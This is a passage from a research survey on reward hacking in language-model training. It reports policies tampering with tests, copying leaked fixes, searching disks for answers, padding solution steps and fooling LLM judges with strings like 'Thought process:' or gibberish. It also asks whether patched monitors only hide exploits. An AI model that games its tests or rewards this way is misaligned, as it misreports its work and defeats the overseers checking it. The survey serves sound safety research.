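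With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4%) were exploitable. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Some of the differences counted as exploits could be legitimate alternatives, and on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. Both attackers had also seen the beginning of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. By any of these counts, the exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a verifier that seems to have no exploits left against this year's model may still have some that the next model can find.

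Rajan next had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, while an LLM judge decided whether the tests would work. The judge declared 7 of 8 exploitable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1 of those repairs. Over four versions of the procedure, 61 of the judge's approvals could be settled by running the tests, and 31 of them were right. The new test rejected the correct fix in 14 cases and accepted both the fix and the exploit in 16.

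Eight tasks are too few for a precise failure rate, and the mistakes came from the judge and the test writer, so they don't show that the verifiers couldn't be repaired. Rajan later required every new test to accept the reference and reject the exploit when run, and this procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding model. Programs have an advantage here because developers can run a proposed repair and see what it does. But each of these tests blocks one known wrong answer, and the verifier may still accept others.

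The benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 still had exploits after its developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, once with access to the tests and once without, and found exploits in 23. One task required a program that rewrites database queries, but a table of the 16 queries in the tests was accepted. Another required a security option for untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Both exploits worked because a test suite covers a finite number of cases, which isolation would not change.

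### Patching in large training runs

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this problem on a larger scale, in environments for a model trained mainly on coding tasks. In early experiments, policies often found the published fix instead of writing their own. One policy, asked to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected source code. Xiaomi removed build logs, cached files and later project history, and cut off network access.

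Xiaomi then gave an attacking agent examples of earlier exploits and told it to look for more. The agent found many that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated this until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any of the environments.

Xiaomi still audited the policy throughout training because the policy might find shortcuts that the attacking agent had missed. An LLM grader compared attempts at the same task, and solutions that it confirmed depended on a leaked or outside answer received zero reward. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts for both versions of the model.

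This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the cleaned verifiers had no exploits left. Each training step contained about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be roughly 500. The figure includes only exploits the grader confirmed. Training also removed the reward for those exploits, and Xiaomi had earlier trained the model on examples in which it recognized and corrected its own attempts to cheat. Either measure could have helped keep the rate low, as could the cleanup.

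A separate comparison suggests that without the grader, policies that learn from test results alone increasingly suppress error messages, relax validation and change settings to suit the evaluation. Such changes make a pass more likely, but most maintainers would reject them. They don't depend on leaked answers, so removing leaks can't stop them. The developers also wanted maintainable code, which the tests did not measure.

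*Maco-RL* illustrates how quickly a single leak can distort training. In one early run, the policy used leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts on CodeWorld, a set of feature-writing tasks. These attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The tasks were hard, and in an initial screening a model had failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of the 3,104. With so few successes that didn't use leaked code, the policy would have learned a great deal from the copied ones. The code had leaked through several places, including build folders and package caches, and the developers removed those they had identified.

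Removing the answer doesn't necessarily stop a policy from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with no network access and no later history in the files. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway. Typically, a model tried to solve the task first and looked for later versions of the code when it got stuck. Some went on to inspect deleted data or search the whole disk. The sandbox blocked these attempts, but models with this habit will look for the same leaks in every new environment, so developers can't assume that a leak they overlooked will go unnoticed.

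Reflection AI also kept looking for faults after it cleaned its environments. It compared attempts at the same task and investigated cases where nearly identical code changes received different grades. The Qwen team used a monitor during training as well. In these companies' runs, patching was part of ongoing maintenance, and none of them relied on a verifier they considered finished.

### Weak tests that did little harm

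A verifier may be good enough before patching removes every exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how ordinary weak tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before the data existed. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with a different set (about 105 per task). The comparison used five random seeds, with 400 training steps each.

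On new tasks, the policy trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on its advantage. Zhang scored both policies with the larger sets, which if anything should have favored the policy trained on them. The weaker tests did inflate the training reward by 8.4 points. About 48% of the rewarded answers that failed the larger sets were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems in the tests or the task descriptions.

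The policy did not learn to produce more of these errors. Their share was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. In this report's terms, they remained accepted errors and did not become exploits. One possible reason is that they were ordinary mistakes specific to each task, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Two other small models showed the same pattern, except that the share declined in one.

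Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur. Before training, the model answered each task 16 times. The share of answers that passed the original tests but failed the larger set correlated strongly with errors that were later rewarded (0.80, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Developers could use such a check to decide which test suites to strengthen first.

These results don't carry over easily to large coding agents, because the models were small, the tasks were short and the training lasted only 400 steps. An agent that can edit files and inspect its environment has shortcuts that work on thousands of tasks, as the CodeWorld leak did. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that models will learn to exploit every hole in a verifier. An overlooked case in one task's tests may matter much less than a fault in a harness shared by many tasks.

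### What "no exploit found" shows

A patching loop can stop only when someone fails to find an exploit, so the meaning of that failure matters. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and an attacker makes 49 independent attempts, the number of unhinted attacks that Zhong and colleagues ran with Gemini on KernelBench. If none succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

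$$(1-p)^{49} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.059$. Zero successes are therefore compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. For three attempts, the corresponding figure is 63%. This is why the loop that declared KernelBench robust after three failures could be so wrong. Zeng and colleagues report that 201 of the 295 tasks Opus 5 could at first exploit had no successful unhinted attack in three attempts after patching. Some of those tasks probably still have exploits that a fourth or tenth attempt would find.

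A training run makes far more attempts than a test. If a policy stumbles on an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 49 attempts would miss it 99.5% of the time. In a training step of 25,000 attempts, about the size Xiaomi used, it would appear 2.5 times on average, and at least once in 92% of steps. If the exploit earns the only reward in a group of answers to the same question, training will reinforce it strongly. To rule out such an exploit with 95% confidence, developers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

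That calculation assumes the exploit works on every task. If it works on only one, and each step includes 16 attempts at that task, it would appear about once in 600 steps. A shared harness therefore makes patching more efficient, but any exploit that remains in it has thousands of chances per step to appear and be rewarded.

Real attempts aren't independent either. An attacking model tends to repeat the same ideas, so 49 attempts may contain far fewer than 49 different approaches. An attacker can also search in the wrong place. Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks with scientific graders, and it failed on all of them. Rajan then corrupted the reference answers to 40 such tasks in simple ways and found that five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the requested locations were replaced with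 "not a number". The agent had tried four of these five tasks without success.

When attackers do find exploits, developers can estimate how many they are missing with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort the successful attacks into types. If there are $n$ successes, and $f_1$ types have appeared exactly once, then the probability that the next success will be of a new type is approximately

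$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reasoning is that many types of exploit seen only once suggest many more still to be found. In an invented example, 200 successful attacks include 90 that overwrite the timer, 60 that store old outputs, 38 that read leftover memory, and 12 that are each the only one of their type. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. Developers then patch the three common types, and attackers succeed 40 more times, with 10 types appearing once. The patches have made attacks succeed far less often, but the chance that the next success is of a new type has risen to about 10/40, or 25%, so exploits have not run out.

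This estimate would make the results of patching studies easier to compare, but it applies only to the same attacker and the same version of the verifier, so it doesn't predict what a stronger model would find. It also depends on how finely people divide exploits into types. If attackers find no exploits, $n$ is zero and the formula gives no answer, which leaves only the bound on the success rate.

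Software security researchers have long argued over a similar question, whether finding vulnerabilities uses them up. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined vulnerability records for several operating systems and found no strong evidence that the supply was shrinking. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied seven and a half years of the operating system OpenBSD. They found that reports of vulnerabilities present from the start declined, but slowly, and that the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. If verifiers behave similarly, patching would reduce the number of exploits in stable code without exhausting them soon. The comparison is loose, because automated attackers search much faster than people did then, and they keep improving. Verifiers for new tasks also bring new code, with bugs that nobody has had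 time to find.

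## Can a learned reward model be repaired in the same way?

Developers can attack and repair a reward model in rounds, as they do with a verifier. They collect bad answers that it scores too highly, add them to its training data as rejected answers, and train it again. When developers edit a verifier, they can limit the change to answers that meet a stated condition, but retraining a reward model changes parameters that it uses to score every answer.

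Suppose one training step lowers the score of a bad answer $b$. The score of any other answer $z$ then changes by roughly

$$\Delta r(z) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta r(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta r(b)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta r$ measures how strongly a score depends on each parameter. If the two gradients point in similar directions, $z$ loses points too, even if it is a good answer, and if they point in opposite directions, $z$ gains points. Its score stays the same only if the gradients are perpendicular. These side effects can be useful, since rejecting one piece of gibberish may lower the scores of many others, but they can also be harmful, so developers have to measure whether a retraining did more good than harm.

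A reward model can also become less reliable without anyone changing it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy's outputs drift away from the text the reward model was trained on. They consider full retraining at every step too computationally demanding, so they update only a small scoring component, which also takes the policy's internal activations as input. With this update, their policies won more comparisons on a chat benchmark. But the update uses no new human labels and treats the highest-reward answer in each group as the best, so it would further favor an exploit that already earns the top score.

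### Why neural networks have adversarial examples

The best-known theory comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label. To test this, they altered images very slightly so that a network misclassified them, for instance a dog as a cat, and relabeled each image with the network's wrong answer. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a second network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations therefore contained patterns that help predict the labels of ordinary images.

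If reward models work the same way, some of their errors come from patterns that make them more accurate on ordinary answers. The preference for long answers is a rough parallel, although people can see that pattern. A reward model that ignored length might predict human preferences slightly less well. Removing such an error would then reduce accuracy on ordinary answers, whereas preventing submissions from overwriting a verifier's timer would not.

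Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He constructed image alterations that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. At least some adversarial examples therefore come from accidental flaws in a single network.

One way to tell the two apart is to test whether an adversarial answer for one reward model also fools others, since a useful pattern in shared data should mislead several models and an accident only one. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer for attacks on one leading reward model and none between two others. This gives Nakkiran only limited support, because the attack searched for answers on which two reward models disagree, which favors errors that don't transfer.

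### Gradual decline and sudden jumps

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a reward model's errors add up during optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model, which they called the gold model, stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score followed one formula when they generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest reward, and another under reinforcement learning:

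$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers, and returns to zero when $d = 4$. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

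These smooth curves are consistent with diffuse errors. A policy would shift gradually toward many slightly overrated features, none of which would stand out. A loophole in a verifier should instead produce a jump, as when a kernel suddenly appears to take no time.

Later experiments don't bear out this contrast. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, an LLM judge for mathematics gave sensible rewards for about 450 training iterations. Then the reward surged, because the policy had begun to answer with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a training run that used a judge went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. The sudden perfect score from Karpathy's judge is another example of sudden failure. Scorers with fixed rules can also fail gradually. When Helff and colleagues trained a model against their train-puzzle verifier, the gap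 between apparent and real success grew slowly.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers an explanation for the timing that doesn't depend on the kind of scorer. If a policy writes $N$ answers per step, a share $p$ of them follow some pattern, and the scorer accepts that pattern with probability $f$, then the pattern earns about $Npf$ rewards per step, which the paper calls its exposure. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

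In one experiment, researchers trained a small policy against seven LLM judges in 36 runs and tracked 14 known patterns, such as "{" and "Thought process:". The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Exploitation took hold after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. Each reward makes the pattern more common, so its growth speeds up. A rare string with a high acceptance rate can therefore go unnoticed for hundreds of steps before it takes over. A smooth decline may simply mean that the policy already had the habits that the scorer overrates.

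### Adversarial training in two rounds

Bukharin and colleagues give the most direct evidence on repair. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ likes and a second reward model $R_2$ strongly dislikes. For a question $x$ and answer $y$, the attacker receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

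The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary model's answers to the question. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model scores at −2 earns 21, while an answer that both score at 1 earns −9. The attacker therefore looks for answers that only the target overrates.

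They attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and an independent judge ranked them the other way around.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | A weakness the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that repeat the question |
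| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

The paper summarizes the success rate as over 80%, which matches the human judgments except for the largest model, whose rate is slightly lower. The 24% may be too low, since adversarial answers can also fool an LLM judge.

To make the repair, the researchers trained new 8-billion-parameter reward models. Each round added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, with an ordinary answer marked as chosen and an adversarial answer marked as rejected. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A policy trained against the repaired model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as a policy trained against a conventional model. The two rounds tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672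 GPU-hours.

The side effects were small on average. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It fell by about one point on ordinary chat and rose by almost three on difficult chat. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar.

The result is encouraging, but it shows only that this attack procedure stopped working. The procedure can't find an answer that both reward models overrate, and it is sensitive to its settings. In an earlier test on a simulated task, giving the two models equal weight cut its success rate from 93% to 16%. The attack may therefore have failed as much because of its own limits as because of the repair. The researchers also did not repair the three large models they had attacked.

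Research on image classifiers gives a reason for caution. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses against adversarial examples. They broke six completely and one partially, mostly with attacks designed for each defense.

### Four rounds of new preference data

A more common repair is to collect fresh preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds in a simulation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

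Overoptimization decreased with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive over the same range. Improvements became small after the third round, though, and none of the ways the researchers organized the process eliminated overoptimization.

Two choices that helped in these experiments resemble good practice with verifiers. Training each new reward model on the data from all earlier rounds worked better than using only the latest data. Developers do something similar when they keep old exploits as regression tests. Starting each round with a fresh copy of the original policy also helped, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when training continued with a better one.

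The study can't show whether more rounds would remove the remaining errors, because its models were tiny by current standards and each round used preferences on only 1,000 instructions. The flattening after round three might reflect a limit of the method or the limited capacity of a 70-million-parameter network. A larger reward model, with 160 million parameters, did consistently better.

### Attacks beyond readable text

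Adv-RM's attacker had to write more or less normal language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They let an attacking model write as usual, then used a fixed random table to replace each token with another, which turned the text into gibberish. The target reward model scored the gibberish, and the attacker learned only from that score.

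The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 points and the trained attacker's gibberish an average of 43.8. All 800 attacks scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Another version of the attack, which used a different model's token numbers instead of a random table, succeeded 97.6% of the time. One question asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's reply repeated programming terms such as "Concat" among fragments of several languages, and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

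Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5. The reward model therefore handles most gibberish correctly, and its errors occur on particular inputs that a search has to find. These errors are also hard to trace to any part of the text. In the version with another model's token numbers, the first 1,792 tokens of an attack scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored more than 30. No short phrase explains the score, so a filter has no obvious text to block.

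A policy in normal training is unlikely to write this kind of gibberish, because it has no replacement table and training usually penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. The attack is more useful for showing what adversarial training on readable answers leaves untested. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on such text, but leave that for future work.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

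A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models on hard competition mathematics, first by searching for strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. With 100 tokens, they raised the average score that one small model gave to wrong solutions from 0.31 to 0.92, even on problems not used in the search. The gain was only 0.06 on a larger model from the same family, and scores from a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fell slightly.

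The Qwen model looked like the best of these scorers under that attack. But when the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The Qwen model is designed to detect wrong steps, and its reward is the lowest score of any step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mistake, so it gets the maximum reward.

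This exploit arose because the scorer did not require progress toward a solution, and the obvious patch is to reject any solution without a final answer. Searching for adversarial strings could not have revealed the exploit, because that search only added tokens to solutions that already contained errors.

With the small model as the scorer, reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, although nearly all the solutions were wrong. A short list of patches could not fix this failure, because the policy had learned a general way of writing that sounds like competent mathematics.

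### Rules and judges on the same mathematics

Most comparisons of verifiers with learned scorers use different tasks for each, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares them on the same mathematics problems. Three rule-based checkers were right about more than 99% of the answers they accepted, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. The average rose to 22% on the hardest dataset, and one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers to general science questions. Wrong rejections affected stronger models more, because those models solved problems whose answers could take many forms.

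A policy can't exploit a wrong rejection, but it loses the reward for a correct answer. The researchers therefore had an LLM judge recheck every answer the rules rejected. Policies trained this way reached an average accuracy of 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for policies trained with rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate, and it became better at recognizing both correct and incorrect answers in an ordinary test. But the policy broke this improved judge at iteration 450, while the same training did not break the original judge, which had the same underlying network and lower accuracy. Lyu and colleagues found that the improved judge was more vulnerable because it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, up from 13%, and "Thought process:" on 61%, up from 37%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers had made the judge worse on strings that were not in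 the data, which is the kind of side effect that the gradient formula allows.

The kind of judge mattered as much as its accuracy. Most judges in the study write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but the xVerify family gives its verdict directly. The smallest xVerify model accepted almost none of the adversarial answers. When a policy was trained against a larger one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of a check by GPT-4o throughout training. The researchers suggest that adversarial answers can steer a judge's written reasoning. Training a judge only to separate right from wrong may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features.

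### Patching a judge against single tokens

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a collapsed training run, in which the policy had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution", which a 72-billion-parameter judge marked as correct. The researchers tried ten such "master keys" on a range of judges. Some large open models accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 60% to 90% of questions, and GPT-4o accepted a lone colon on up to 35%.

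To make the repair, they had a language model begin a solution to each of 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it as wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 existing ones and trained two new judges, called Master-RM. None of the ten master keys appeared in the added data, but the smaller judge still rejected almost all of them, including punctuation marks that look nothing like the sentences in the new examples. On a dataset of general reasoning questions, it accepted a colon 2.9% of the time, and the larger judge accepted a comma 5.1% of the time.

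The repair did no visible harm to the smaller judge, which agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers as often as an earlier judge trained without the new examples. The shared parameters helped here, because training on one kind of bad example also protected the judge against other kinds. A verifier patch that blocks "Solution" doesn't block a colon unless someone writes a rule that covers both.

Ten fixed phrases are a weak test, though, because an attacker that adapts to Master-RM might find new ones that fool it. No such attack appears to have been published.

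Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs with a narrower patch, a rule that rejected one particular pattern. In all four, the policy exploited a different pattern, and in three, exposure had correctly predicted which one. The policy could easily find a replacement because the researchers had planted all 14 patterns in its fine-tuning data. Without planting, the patterns were so rare (19 of 174,760 answers) that the policy exploited none within 300 steps. A judge with many known weaknesses can therefore still be safe to train against for a while, as Zhang's leaky test suites were.

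### Exploits that someone can name

Several exploits of learned scorers are as discrete as software bugs. Rahman and colleagues trained judges that check a solution step by step and used them to reward a policy. Without restrictions on format, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one it could solve. The judge graded the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward was perfect and accuracy on real tests was close to zero.

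The patch was ordinary code that required a solution to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. After this change, the policy trained with the best judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded by checking the final answer against the true one. The format rules don't stop the policy from solving only an easier problem than the one it was given, so the judge still has to detect that.

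Two further exploits came from the formulas that turned the judge's verdicts into a reward. One formula was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the judge and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has 19 steps, 2 of them wrong. Splitting the correct steps until there are 39 in total raises $k/n$ from 0.89 to 0.95 without improving anything. The policy learned to do this. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several lines. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step.

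Neither formula contains a neural network, so anyone can find the fault by reading the formula, though the judge also contributed by missing errors in long solutions. Developers who use a learned scorer therefore also have ordinary code to debug, and some apparent reward model failures may be bugs in that code.

*Gaia2*, where a single style check stopped the policy from overwhelming a judge with code, also shows how much of a judge's work a program can take over. The benchmark has agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its scorer uses exact rules to check details such as which contact received a message and whether actions happened in the right order, and uses an LLM only to check flexible text. In a test on 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of the attempts this scorer accepted were correct, compared with 53% when an LLM judged alone. Giving the LLM less to decide removed nearly all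 the accepted errors in that test, without any retraining.

### The four criteria applied to both scorers

| Criterion | Verifiers | Learned scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can locate the cause | Usually, in the code, its surroundings or an omitted test | Developers can often name the pattern that fools the scorer, but not the parameters responsible |
| A repair leaves other verdicts alone | Often, after corrections. Some KernelBench patches at first rejected every honest kernel | Roughly, on average, for Adv-RM and Master-RM. Fine-tuning for accuracy made another judge easier to fool |
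| Developers can show that a repair closes a whole class | Sometimes, as with file permissions | Only where ordinary code does the blocking |
| The supply of exploits runs out | For some attackers, on a few well-isolated benchmarks | For one attack method, after two rounds |

The third row shows the clearest difference. No matter how well Master-RM does on ten test phrases, nobody can read its parameters the way they would read a file permission.

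The evidence that reward models can be repaired without introducing new errors is weaker than the table suggests. A benchmark average can stay about the same while many individual verdicts change, and a policy in training would exploit the few that changed for the worse. There is a better-developed test for verifier patches, which is to run the patched verifier on stored honest solutions.

The last row compares very different experiments, so it doesn't show that a reward model's exploits are easier to exhaust. Zhong and colleagues' attacker could read KernelBench's code and was still finding exploits after 14 rounds, while Adv-RM's attacker saw only scores and stopped after two. None of these studies of learned scorers counts the new kinds of exploit found in each round by an attacker that changes its methods, so Good's estimate of what remains unseen can't be applied to them.

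When rules and a learned scorer, xVerify, graded the same mathematics, both remained reliable during training. But xVerify only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference, and a reward model for open-ended writing has no reference to compare with. The evidence that a learned scorer can remain reliable through a long training run comes mainly from tasks that a program could almost grade by itself.

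## Do patches remove exploitation or only the part that can be seen?

If developers find fewer exploits after a patch, the policy may be exploiting the scorer less, or they may be noticing less of the exploitation. The complaint that patching hides exploits covers three claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

The simplest claim is that patches remove the exploits that auditors notice and leave the rest. This could be true even if the policy doesn't change. To test it, researchers need to count the exploits a second time, using a method that doesn't miss the same ones as the audit that guided the patches.

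A stronger claim is that the policy learns to exploit in less visible ways. This claim is about change during training, so it needs more than one count. The counts have to show that a detector catches a shrinking share of the exploits that a more reliable check finds, and that the share doesn't shrink in a similar run without the patch.

The policy may also keep a general habit of looking for exploits after particular ones are closed. To test this, researchers need loopholes that weren't in the policy's training and a comparison with a policy that didn't learn to exploit anything.

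Many of the relevant experiments add a penalty to the reward but leave the loophole open. A penalty counts as a patch because it changes the score, but the policy still gets rewarded for the exploit whenever it avoids the penalty.

### What Qwen's monitor counted

Before training its coding model, the Qwen team closed some known leaks by removing project history from after the target fix and cutting off network access for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* then compares the pass rates of attempts that included suspicious behavior with the overall pass rate of 59.99%.

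| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's own history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing edits by how the grader might work | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
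| Changing the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Five of the seven behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates, which the team takes as a sign that its clean-up had reduced the advantage of several known leaks. Retrieving a published solution was still associated with a pass rate 12 points above average. But these are only associations. For example, a policy may tamper with tests mostly on hard tasks, where it would usually have failed anyway.

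The categories are also broad. One attempt that the team lists as test tampering created a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers normally do. A count based on such categories can both miss exploits and include honest work.

To deal with the remaining leaks, the team added a monitor during training. It recorded each attempt's commands, network use, file edits and final code, and compared them with a list of known shortcuts, such as opening the original developers' fix. A match reduced the reward. An LLM agent periodically reviewed recent attempts, mainly those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the list.

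The table compares policies trained without and with the monitor. A clean pass is one that did not trigger it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Exploit-based passes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

Defenders of patching can point to the 20-point rise in clean passes in the first column. This suggests that the policy learned to do the tasks, because only hiding its exploits would not have increased the number it solved without exploits.

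That reply depends on an accurate count of exploits, but the monitor that sets the penalty also does the counting. An exploit that matches none of its patterns is counted as a clean pass. The total pass rate, including both clean and exploit-based passes, is 68.79% without the monitor and 61.09% with it. The reported rise of 20.31 points in clean passes could occur if the policy had learned nothing new about programming but 20.31 of the 28.57 points of exploit-based passes had moved to forms that the monitor missed. The figures would be the same if the policy had given up exploits and learned to solve more tasks.

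The team could distinguish between these explanations by running both policies with no network access or project history, which would leave nothing to retrieve, and checking whether the advantage in clean passes remained. It cut off network access for this reason in another evaluation in the same paper. It could also run accepted code on inputs that the tests omit. Rajan did this with 873 attempts from a coding model's training data and found that 19.4% had passed the tests with code that behaved differently from the real fix. Some of those differences may be harmless, but a monitor that checks only for leaked answers would miss all of them.

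More training records would not help, since Moya and colleagues proved that wrong answers the verifier accepted can't be identified from a training record alone. The agent that searched for leaks in *MiMo-V2.6* added outside information, because it found routes that the developers had not seen in training.

### A count that training could not influence

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, provide the kind of count that Qwen's experiment lacks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 software tasks with eight kinds of loophole. A separate program checked whether each solution was really correct, and in the comparisons below neither the training procedure nor the repair system had access to its results.

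The paper's own method repairs verifiers while training continues. When an attempt appears to exploit a verifier, the policy keeps its reward for that attempt, and a language model writes a patch for future attempts. The system accepts the patch only if it leaves the task description and scored tests intact, makes the exploit fail, and still lets known good solutions pass. It then tries the same repair on similar tasks.

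The table compares this with other responses. Its last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the policy really solved in at least one of eight attempts. That share was 24.17% before reinforcement learning.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploits during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.67% |
| Penalty from an LLM that reads the reasoning and code | 39.55% | 24.17% |
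| Penalty from an LLM that reads only the code, without comments | 0.25% | 39.17% |
| Penalty from programs that inspect and rerun the code | 0.14% | 38.33% |
| Leave the attempt out of training | 0.23% | 40.00% |
| Remove the whole task | 44.62% | 21.67% |
| Repair the verifier and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.67% |

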